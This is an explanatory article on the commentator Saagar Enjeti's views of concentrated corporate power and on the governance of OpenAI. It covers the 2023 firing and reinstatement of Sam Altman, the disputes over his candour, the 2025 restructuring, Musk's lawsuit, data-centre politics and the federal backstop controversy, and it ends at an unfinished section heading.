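# Saagar Enjeti on OpenAI, Sam Altman and the power of AI company leaders

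## Who Saagar Enjeti is and how OpenAI was set up

Saagar Enjeti is an American journalist and political commentator who co-hosts *Breaking Points*, a news and opinion show on YouTube and podcast platforms. He belongs to the populist right, which sets ordinary people against economic and political elites and takes conservative positions on nation and culture. OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. Arguments about Altman often conflate the question of who inside OpenAI can overrule or remove him with the question of how much power executives like him hold over government, public money and the public. Enjeti had firm opinions about powerful companies well before OpenAI became famous. OpenAI began with an unusual arrangement for restraining its leaders.

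### Career and the show

Enjeti made his name as White House correspondent for the Daily Caller, a conservative news site that the broadcaster Tucker Carlson co-founded, and interviewed Donald Trump four times. In 2019 he moved to *Rising*, an online morning show from the Washington newspaper The Hill. His co-host was Krystal Ball, a former congressional candidate and MSNBC host who spoke for the populist left. In early 2021 he told the computer scientist Lex Fridman, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Saagar Enjeti*, that people thought he was "nuts" to join *Rising*, because he had an offer to keep covering the White House and could have done that for good.

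Ball and Enjeti also wrote a book, *The Populist's Guide to 2020*, which Strong Arm Press published in 2020. Its subtitle, listed on the *Saagar Enjeti* author page of the policy journal American Affairs, refers to the rise of a new right and a new left. By then Enjeti was hosting a second programme, *The Realignment*, with Marshall Kosloff at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. In *The Realignment Ep. 24*, Kosloff had Ball and Enjeti on as guests to argue for their respective populisms.

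The pair left The Hill at the end of May 2021 and launched *Breaking Points* on June 7. They complained of subtle pressure under a corporate owner. Most of the show's revenue comes from paying subscribers, and some comes from advertising. In 2022, the show cost about $1 million a year to run.

Each episode covers several of the day's stories, usually with one host from the populist left and one from the populist right commenting on each. Ball and Enjeti normally host on Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays. Ryan Grim and Emily Jashinsky, who joined in September 2022, host on Wednesdays, and on Fridays a changing group talks more informally from home. Enjeti defended this openly partisan format on the Lex Fridman Podcast, when he and Ball were still at *Rising*. He argued that most people already know what has happened, so journalism now consists largely of explaining it, and that audiences can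 allow for a host's viewpoint when the host declares it.

In June 2026 the YouTube channel had about 2.05 million subscribers and 1.2 billion views. That March the show ranked 16th among podcasts on YouTube in the United States, though only 72nd on Spotify. A large audience does not necessarily mean political influence, and Enjeti has been modest about his. Karthik Purushothaman interviewed him for the Indian news site The Wire in February 2021, when *Rising* had just passed a million subscribers. In the interview, *The American ‘Populist Right’ After Trump*, Enjeti said that a Wall Street Journal column would still count for far more on Capitol Hill than anything he said, although congressional staff might be watching.

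### Elites and corporate power

Enjeti stated his view of companies most plainly in the same interview. Purushothaman had asked about China's treatment of Alibaba and Ant, describing them as nationalised, and about a socialist proposal to nationalise American technology firms. Beijing had in fact halted Ant's share sale and opened an antitrust inquiry into Alibaba. Enjeti told The Wire that a country should not let groups of firms have "massive economic, political and social control" over it. He did not want the government to own everything either, and he objected to Xi Jinping silencing Jack Ma, the founder of both companies. He said libertarians treat a massive Google as the only alternative to state ownership. He thought anti-monopoly policy and regulation offered a middle way, which he called an old American tradition.

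That standard is broader than the usual antitrust concern about prices. A firm could fail it by having too much influence over politics or social life, even if it charged its customers nothing. But Enjeti did not say how to judge when control becomes "massive", and he left the actual limits for a later debate.

Enjeti blamed executives less than he blamed the people who took the United States into Iraq, signed the North American Free Trade Agreement and wrote the trade rules that, in his view, let China dominate. He placed the most blame on that second group, and thought the populist left and right could cooperate only on attacking it. Their other goals, he said, are opposed, and one side has to win. He supports unions and higher wages on the conservative ground that people with secure incomes can afford to marry and have children.

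Enjeti said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that to see how a small group keeps so much power in a country that votes, "you have to understand systems of power and the incentives within systems". His example was Trump's attempt to withdraw troops from Syria. The generals ask for six months, then come back without a plan and ask for six more. By then the midterm elections have arrived and the president has to think about re-election. The officials believe they are right, and they outlast the politicians without needing to conspire. Enjeti said the trouble is that there are "less democratic checks on the people and the systems that are on autopilot".

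In Enjeti's account, business influences government through appointments. "Personnel is policy, man," he told Fridman. Barack Obama staffed an administration with people from Bill Clinton's, among them Larry Summers (who joined OpenAI's board in 2023), and in Enjeti's view ended up with Clinton's economic policies. Trump promised to drain the swamp, then hired Gary Cohn from the bank Goldman Sachs and Steven Mnuchin, and the main result was a large tax cut for corporations and the rich. Enjeti probably puts too much weight on hiring. Republicans in Congress had wanted a corporate tax cut for years and would likely have passed one under a different Treasury secretary. But he does describe how an industry can get its way without bribing anybody. Bribery itself didn't worry him much, and he said that "we actually live in the least corrupt age in American campaign finance". He objected to the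 distribution of wealth in general, which leaves people feeling that "our politics only seems to work for the people who have money". He compared the present to the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century.

He applied similar reasoning to the media. *Saagar Enjeti Rising*, Curt Mills's July 2020 profile in The American Conservative, opens with Enjeti saying "It's about power, man." He was talking about his political show, *Rising*. It mattered to him that a show outside the usual party lines existed and had real viewers, and that "The donors don't control this." The thought is that whoever pays for a programme ends up deciding what it can say, so a commentator needs an audience large enough to do without patrons. Mills also gave a reason to discount the claim a little. Around the time Enjeti joined The Hill, he interviewed Rudolph Giuliani in a piece labelled "sponsored content", apparently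 one of a series his predecessor had started. The claim fits subscriber-funded *Breaking Points* better than it fitted *Rising*. In Mills's paraphrase, Enjeti also champions anti-monopoly politics and finds excessive economic concentration unstable.

Enjeti does not object to founders simply because they are rich. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he spoke admiringly of Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. He said Musk took enormous risks and hired well, and that "nobody wills SpaceX into existence just for the money". Asked about Vladimir Putin and whether power changes leaders, he replied that it reveals who they are. So in 2021 he judged powerful individuals partly by their character and purpose, while worrying about systems that nobody can vote out. These two standards can conflict when an admired founder runs a company with few outside checks, a case he did not discuss.

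Enjeti also had little faith in populist politicians. In *Does Populism Matter?*, an essay in the summer 2021 issue of American Affairs, he looked back on the book he had written with Ball. He had been a leading proponent of the idea that a lasting populist moment had come. Then Trump dropped most of his 2016 economic promises, campaigned against cultural liberalism in 2020, and won ten million more votes than in 2016. Enjeti concluded that populism "is not a policy platform; it is simply a campaign tool". Worse, he thought, populists who govern badly help the people they attack, because their incompetence gives elites "the ultimate mandate to maintain power". By that reasoning, public anger at a company or a class of executives does little to restrain them unless somebody competent turns it into rules.

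### Commentary as evidence

None of these statements is about OpenAI. They show the assumptions Enjeti brought to the subject, but they are not evidence of an opinion of Altman that he never voiced. The main evidence for his opinion of Altman is what he says on his show. A show that airs several times a week provides a dated record of first reactions, and a judgment that a host repeats over months is good evidence of what he thinks. A single remark is weaker evidence, because hosts speak before the facts are known, read other people's words aloud, exaggerate for effect, and sometimes argue a side to keep the conversation moving.

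Enjeti's silence on a topic is even weaker evidence of his views. He admitted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that before the 2020 election he would sometimes avoid a topic, or think about it from his political team's point of view. He said he stopped after refusing to tell his right-wing audience that the election was stolen.

The episode list for iHeartPodcasts' *Breaking Points with Krystal and Saagar* has 27 entries dated March 17 to April 11, 2025. Five of the descriptions name only hosts other than Enjeti, and two name no host. Attributing a statement to *Breaking Points* therefore doesn't prove that Enjeti said it, and an episode title doesn't prove any host's exact view.

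Machine transcripts make it harder to tell which words are Enjeti's. One transcript of his Lex Fridman Podcast interview has no speaker labels and renders his name as "Sagar Anjati" at the start and "Sagar and Jetty" at the end. Partway through, a speaker says "the true power currently lies with the autopilot", meaning the deep state, a supposed hidden government of permanent officials. The speaker is almost certainly Fridman, summing up what Enjeti has said, because the sentence opens with "so what you're saying is". The next speaker, evidently Enjeti, objects that people imagine officials plotting together when the officials are merely doing what they believe is right. Quoting the first line as Enjeti's would attribute to him the theory he was trying to qualify. A few lines earlier someone says "obviously there's deep state", but the text alone does not show which man it was, so a reader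 would have to check the recording.

### OpenAI's design, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI's founders also worried about concentrated power and tried to address it through the organisation's legal form. In December 2015, Altman, Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from backers. A nonprofit can pay salaries and sell things, but it has no shareholders and cannot distribute profits. Its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose was to develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity, free of the need to earn a financial return. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI also committed to avoid uses of advanced AI that would "unduly concentrate power" and declared that its primary duty was to humanity.

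OpenAI struggled to raise enough money through donations. By its own later account, it received roughly $130 million, a small part of the sum pledged, while the cost of the computing power needed to train leading models kept rising. Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI added a capped-profit company, whose investors could earn a return only up to a fixed limit, with anything beyond it going to the nonprofit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their money. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, so if the stake turned out to be worth $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap would limit returns only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, but its founders had that outcome in mind. They thought that if the company's machines did much of the world's work, its early backers should not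 keep all the proceeds. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

OpenAI capped investors' returns and put its profit-making company under nonprofit control, meaning that a charity's board had final authority over it. Investors therefore had a claim on profits but not the usual shareholder power to elect directors. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The board could also dismiss the chief executive without investors' consent. Altman took up that post in 2019.

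On paper this was a stronger check than most technology founders face, since many of them hold enough votes to block their own removal. But only a handful of directors held this power. They chose their own successors, and no shareholder or member of the public could vote them out. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, were the main outside authority over them. The board had final legal authority, but the company depended on Microsoft's money and on employees whose pay included a share of future profits. A decision that wiped out those profits could also drive away the people and capital the mission needed. The directors tested their authority in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman.

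## Who controls OpenAI: the 2023 firing and the move to a for-profit structure

In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg technology conference that people should not trust any one person with AI. He pointed out that he had no special voting shares and said, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." The board fired him five months later, and he returned within a week.

No known transcript, post or article shows whether Enjeti sided with the board, Altman or neither, or what he thought of the restructuring, the lawsuit or the inquiries into Altman's honesty. The events still matter when weighing claims about Altman's power because they tested the main internal check on it.

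### Five days in November

OpenAI's board had six members that autumn. Altman, Brockman (the chairman and company president) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at the company. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left earlier in the year and the board had not replaced them, so the four votes of Sutskever and the outside directors were enough for a majority.

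On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chairman. In a short public statement, which Robison reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023), the board said Altman "was not consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion, learned of the firing only minutes before the public did.

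Brockman resigned the same day. He wrote that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened". O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, presented Brockman's account as an accusation that the directors had exceeded their role. That accusation is legally weak, since OpenAI's rules gave the directors the power they used. Brockman had a better complaint about procedure, since the four directors had deliberated without their chairman and gave Altman no chance to answer them.

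Negotiations over Altman's return continued through the weekend. Murati wanted him back, and on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman, and PBS News Hour's *The OpenAI shakeup and what it means for the future of AI* opened with that news. Altman and Brockman were to run a new research division at Microsoft, but neither started the job.

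On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 of roughly 770 employees signed the first version. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that more than 95 percent had signed by mid-afternoon, while theSkimm's *Microsoft Goes Microhard* put the total at more than 700 people, or over 90 percent. The figures are compatible because the list kept growing, and the commonly cited final count, 738, is about 96 percent of the staff. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said he deeply regretted his part in it.

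Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left, as McGill University's *The OpenAI -Sam Altman drama* (2023) noted a week later. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers took the third seat. As concessions, Altman accepted an outside investigation of the affair, and he and Brockman did not get their board seats back at once. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, a position it gave up in July 2024.

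### Why the directors gave way

The directors held their full legal authority until they agreed to give it up, and no court or regulator overruled them. In principle they could have kept Altman out, but by Monday night they risked losing almost all of the company's employees.

Money explains part of the staff's position. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy some of the employees' profit-sharing units at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. An employee with units worth $2 million at that price could have sold some within weeks. If the company collapsed, the units might be worth nothing. Employees had accepted that risk in writing, but such a risk is easy to accept when nobody expects the board to do anything that could make the units worthless.

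Although Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, it made the employees' threat to leave credible. A threat of mass resignation is usually something of a bluff, because 700 people cannot quickly find equivalent work together, but Microsoft offered them jobs and the enormous computing power that work in this field requires. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran OpenAI's models in its own data centres. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that week that Microsoft could continue the work alone.

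The directors also weakened their own position by refusing to explain themselves. Shear, whom they had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account of the week by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insider accounts. Hagey says the directors kept quiet partly to protect Murati, who had given them some of their most detailed evidence. By then Murati was campaigning for Altman's return. Employees therefore had to decide whether to back Altman without knowing the details of the accusation against him. Toner later said that people inside the company had come to believe OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately on his own terms.

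The letter is good evidence of who had leverage, but it doesn't help much in judging whether Altman had been honest with the board, because most of the signatories had never seen the material the directors relied on.

Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm was an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the damage on the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members fear advanced AI. In an essay for the technology site The Information that week, he argued that the directors had misapplied those ideas and could have set back the benefits of AI. Khosla had money at stake and did not have the board's evidence either. But some of the criticism is justified regardless of his opinion. The directors had no plan for keeping the staff and had not warned OpenAI's largest backer, and one of the four who voted for the firing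 changed sides within three days.

The dispute reflected a disagreement about what the board was for. According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". For an ordinary company's board, saying this would be close to admitting misconduct. But OpenAI's board governed a charity, which can in principle decide that its subsidiary does more harm than good. Whether Altman's conduct came close to justifying such a decision is a separate question, and the directors never publicly argued that it did.

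Enjeti's advice to look at systems and incentives was about Washington, but it applies well to OpenAI, where anyone looking only at the formal rules would have expected the board to prevail over Altman. Altman largely conceded this in a March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. He defended his return but said it had become harder to look someone in the eye and tell them that the board can simply fire him.

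### The evidence on Altman's candour

The board's new members hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but no full report. According to the summary, the old board acted within its discretion when it dismissed Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. They also found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side.

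Taylor said that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for the company. Altman rejoined the board and admitted to one mistake, saying he should have shown "more grace and care" in dealing with a former director who he had come to believe was harming OpenAI.

The summary supports Altman less than it first appears to. It rules out several explanations for the firing and criticises the process, but it does not say that Altman had been candid. "Loss of trust" describes the directors' state of mind and leaves open whether they had good reason to distrust him. The lawyers who conducted the review also worked for a board that Altman's return had created, and outsiders could not check their reasoning without the full report.

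In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with a rival. Taylor replied that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these matters, and pointed to the WilmerHale findings. OpenAI has said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it, but this does not address Toner's complaint that he hadn't told the board.

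The same month, Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision, was embarrassed by it, and had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as people do, but that would still mean he missed a severe term. OpenAI dropped the policy.

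Sutskever's evidence became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a deposition in October 2025, he confirmed that in 2023 he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would make the problem disappear. He also acknowledged that much of the material came from Murati and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. The memo shows that the directors had more than a vague feeling to act on, but it also makes their failure to investigate before acting look worse.

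Much of this material was already in circulation in June 2025, when two nonprofit watchdog groups gathered it in a report called "The OpenAI Files". *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) described the report's sources as legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts. The collection is useful, but treating it as independent evidence against Altman would mean counting some of the same testimony twice.

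In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz added new reporting in a 16,000-word New Yorker article whose title asked whether Altman could be trusted. They spoke with more than a hundred people close to Altman, and with Altman himself more than a dozen times. They paid particular attention to the firing, which they call "the blip" and regard as a key to the problems with his leadership, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They also obtained memos that OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, had compiled. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and later co-founded its competitor Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

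The description of Crooked Media's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026), a podcast interview with Marantz, is blunter. It refers to a leader who tells people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true. This summary of a long investigation leaves out the important qualification "alleged."

Amodei and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about anything they say today. That concern applies less to the memos they compiled while they still worked there. People with different jobs and interests also made similar complaints at different times. The evidence makes it likely that senior colleagues had specific grounds for distrusting Altman. It doesn't show that he broke the law or that firing him without warning on a Friday afternoon was a sensible response.

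### The restructuring

The crisis left the nonprofit in charge under different directors, and the next dispute was over whether it should stay in charge. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would no longer control it. The nonprofit would instead receive shares in the corporation and spend the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

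OpenAI argued that it needed to change its structure to raise enough capital. It expected to need far more money than its founders had imagined, and it wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning normal shares with no limit on what they could earn. The terms of its fundraising support this. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. The Japanese group SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in March 2025, could cut the investment to $20 billion if the change was not complete by the end of that year. OpenAI had itself agreed to those terms, which it could then cite as a reason to hurry.

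Opponents said control of OpenAI belonged to the nonprofit and that the nonprofit should not sell it. In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused, but the bid made it harder for OpenAI to put a low price on what the nonprofit would give up. In April a group that included former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so both officials had authority over its charitable assets.

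On May 5, 2025, OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would keep control. It attributed the change to discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It still intended to remove the profit caps and create the public benefit corporation. This weakens part of the December argument, because if OpenAI could issue ordinary shares and leave the nonprofit in charge, its need for capital did not require the nonprofit to give up control.

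OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also received a warrant that gives it a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

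Without the caps, an early investor whose $10 million stake grows to $3 billion keeps all of it, including the $2 billion that would once have gone to the nonprofit. In exchange, the foundation owns about a quarter of the company from the start, without waiting for investors to reach their caps. The foundation does better under this arrangement if OpenAI is very successful, but if OpenAI comes to earn much of the world's income, as the caps were designed for, the old arrangement would probably have given the public more. The warrant makes up some of the difference. New share sales can also shrink the foundation's percentage, and according to WNYC Studios, by the spring of 2026 OpenAI had raised more money than any company ever had and was planning to go public.

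The foundation controls the company with only 26 percent of the shares because it alone appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation and can remove them at any time. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, made that power one of her conditions for not opposing the deal. She also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a new model. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, obtained commitments on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

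These terms are formally stricter than the ones the 2023 board worked under, and two public officials are now watching. But when the deal closed, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. They could remove Altman by replacing the company's board and having the new one dismiss him. But as in November 2023, they would need the staff to stay and the investors to keep investing, and both groups now own ordinary shares in a much more valuable company.

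### Musk v. Altman

Musk tried to undo the change in court. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and he argued that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he helped found into a business for private gain. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit company in 2017, if he controlled it, and that he now owned a competitor, xAI. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk lost in May on the ground that he had sued too late. Because that decision was about timing, Altman's supporters cannot fairly cite it as a finding that he and Brockman kept their promises to donors.

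The lawsuit made a good deal of private correspondence public, including an email Altman sent to OpenAI's board on October 1, 2022, which the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog in July 2026. Altman proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 system, that people could run on their own computers, before the British company Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

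On candour, the email counts slightly in Altman's favour, since he told the directors plainly what the commercial purpose was. It is more awkward for OpenAI's claim to be a different sort of company. Altman recommended giving away a model partly because this would make it harder for new competitors to raise money, though the giveaway would look generous and in keeping with the charter's promise about concentrated power. OpenAI did not release an open language model of that kind until August 2025.

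## How much power and trust AI executives should have

Enjeti's recorded remarks about AI executives are mostly about the industry's effects on jobs, electricity prices and the public finances. A company's board can dismiss its chief executive but has little influence over these effects. He made the remarks on *Breaking Points* and as a guest on TBPN, a daily technology talk show whose hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, are much friendlier to the industry than he is. He usually discusses Altman as one of several executives who make promises to the public and have access to Donald Trump.

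### Jobs and changing assurances

Enjeti's clearest reason for doubting these executives is that their message about jobs has changed. In TBPN's *Stripe x PayPal, Codex Micro, Saagar Enjeti Joins* (2026), broadcast on July 15, he brought up a newspaper article about Altman, Amodei and others who had once warned of heavy job losses. Now, in his mocking paraphrase, they were saying "we actually really misspoke". He reminded Hays that Hays had called the earlier warnings a fundraising device, on the theory that investors will pay more for a machine that replaces workers than for one that helps them. Enjeti did not vouch for that theory, but said that "whether or not any of that is true", the public now firmly believed the warnings.

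The hosts defended the executives reasonably well. Hays quoted Altman, who had said a few days earlier that AI had probably created more jobs than it had destroyed so far, that this had surprised him, and that the trend might continue. Coogan pointed out that some of the famous warnings were stated as probabilities. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of 10 percent unemployment hasn't lied if unemployment stays low. Hays added that companies often blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Enjeti replied that this "doesn't really matter to the person who lost their job".

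His reply explains why people distrust the executives, but it doesn't show that they were dishonest. They may have changed their message because the evidence changed, or because the old message had become unpopular. Private forecasts that contradicted the public ones would help settle the matter, but Enjeti offered none.

He had made a different argument about credibility on the show in October 2025. TBPN Digest, a site that publishes machine-written summaries of the programme, reports that he said the technology insiders who promote AI hardest are also the most likely to limit their own children's screen time. He also thought that companies were promising to transform civilisation but delivering meeting summaries and somewhat better search. In July he still felt that AI had given him nothing to match his first iPhone 4 or a Tesla that drove itself for most of a 12-hour trip. His judgment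 is about consumer products and is weak evidence of what the most capable systems can do.

### Data centres and local control

In the same October appearance, according to TBPN Digest, Enjeti predicted that opposition to data centres would become a national issue in 2026. He argued that the centres compete with rural residents for electricity from an ageing grid and employ few people once built. They use about 40 percent of the electricity in Virginia, where he lives. TBPN Digest also reports that power bills in some communities had risen by up to 267 percent. That number almost certainly comes from a September 2025 Bloomberg News analysis of wholesale electricity prices over five years. Household bills include many other costs and rose far less.

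The forecast proved largely accurate. By July 2026 Trump was publicly defending data centres as "money machines" and attacking New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, for stopping them. Enjeti told TBPN that Trump seemed to have adopted Silicon Valley's argument that the United States must build data centres to stay ahead of China. Hays doubted that this argument would persuade anyone, saying most people would rather lose the AI race than their jobs. Enjeti agreed, and said such people would see no point in a race that left them unemployed.

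He thought residents had learned to distrust promises of future benefits. His example was Amazon's second headquarters in northern Virginia, which excited local estate agents but, he said, never happened. (Amazon opened the first part in 2023 and paused the second.) He also described a Virginia neighbourhood where a data centre's generators are so loud that people have fixed Plexiglas over their windows. "I just think it comes down to control," he said. People who feel they have little say over their lives see a company put up a building that they think might put them out of work.

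Data centres make a good target because they need local permission, which residents can refuse. Residents have no similar say over a chief executive's access to the White House. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) accepts the local complaints about land, energy prices and scarce jobs, but warns that they can distract people from the companies' concentrated power and their political and financial influence. Much of Enjeti's commentary on AI is open to that criticism, because a town can win its fight over a generator without reducing OpenAI's influence in Washington.

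### Why the president needs the companies

Enjeti attributes AI executives' influence to Trump's dependence on them. He told TBPN that when several technology executives stood near Trump at the January 2025 inauguration, he understood how much they needed the president but didn't realize "how much he would need them." Enjeti thinks AI companies' spending on data centres is "literally propping up" the stock market while tariffs and high oil prices drag on the economy. If so, Trump has a reason to protect that spending even if no executive asks him to.

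This differs from the explanation Enjeti gave in 2021, when he thought business got its way mainly through appointments. The newer explanation is probably better, because it would still apply if Trump replaced every adviser. "Literally" is an exaggeration, though, since plenty of companies outside AI make money.

The same dependence worried him in October 2025, when he compared AI shares to internet shares in 1999. According to TBPN Digest, he said that pensions, interest-rate assumptions and growth forecasts all relied on one sector. He also criticised deals in which a supplier finances its own customers. In September 2025, for instance, the chip maker Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill data centres with Nvidia's chips. Such a deal can raise reported sales without bringing in outside money. Enjeti was also uneasy about Masayoshi Son, the head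 of SoftBank, who had earlier pushed the office-rental company WeWork to expand far beyond what its business could support.

One objection, made at the Brookings Institution, is that the staff of AI companies hold more power than their chief executives. The threatened walkout at OpenAI in 2023 is good evidence for this. However, the employees used their power to bring Altman back, and they own shares whose value depends on the same spending. Their influence may restrain an executive who loses their support, but it gives no say to a Virginia homeowner or a pension saver.

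### The backstop dispute

In November 2025, OpenAI's spending commitments led to an argument about public money. *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI* (Bort, 2025) reported that the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to data centre construction and computing purchases, while its revenue was running at $20 billion a year. Altman spread the commitments over roughly eight years, which averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the revenue. OpenAI therefore needed very fast growth and a great deal of borrowed money.

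On November 5 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a Wall Street Journal event that she wanted the government to "backstop" the company's infrastructure loans, meaning promise to cover losses on them. If lenders would charge a company 8 percent interest on $100 billion because they fear it might fail, a government guarantee that lowers the rate to 5 percent saves the company $3 billion a year. The government pays nothing unless the company defaults, but taxpayers carry the risk, so the guarantee is a subsidy even if the company repays its loans.

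Friar first described a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen", but almost immediately retreated to speaking only of the private sector and government each "playing their part" (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). The next day Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg, 2025, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*). He said taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

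Altman's denial was narrower than it sounded. He acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for American chip factories, which would supply companies like his. On October 27, OpenAI had also written to the White House science office asking it to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres. A tax credit is not a loan guarantee, so his denial was accurate, but both use public money to make data centres cheaper. Blaze Media's *Trump tech czar slams OpenAI scheme for federal 'backstop' on spending* cited the letter as possible evidence that the company was contradicting itself.

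The Trump administration rejected the idea within two days. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one leading company failed, others would take its place. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the idea was not under consideration (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). Such a refusal is easy while the company is still growing. Lenders know that governments that rule out rescues in good times often find it hard to refuse them in a crash.

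Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argued that the comparison with banks was wrong, because no technology company is too big to fail and failure is normal in Silicon Valley. He is right about OpenAI's service, since most ChatGPT users could switch to a competitor the same afternoon, whereas a bank's collapse can leave other banks short of cash within hours. His argument is weaker on OpenAI's debts, because if it stopped paying for data centres, the lenders, builders and chip makers that had counted on its money would suffer losses, as would pension funds that own their shares.

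Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested that OpenAI might be following a "deliberate strategy to entangle itself" with the government and the economy, so that Washington would have to pay. She wrote this in a letter of November 18 to Sacks and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, available from the Senate Banking Committee. In a second letter, which Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) released on January 29, she asked Altman when OpenAI would seek a rescue and cited a loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. More than half of that loss was an accounting charge for the changing value of investors' stakes, so OpenAI had used up much less cash than the figure suggests. Warren also objected to circular deals between OpenAI and its suppliers, much as Enjeti had less than two weeks before Friar spoke. Friar's remark shows that OpenAI had considered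 federal support, but neither letter proves that it had taken on debt to force a rescue.

No known recording, transcript or post shows what Enjeti said about the backstop dispute at the time, but he commented on a closely related idea seven months later.

### The proposal for a government stake

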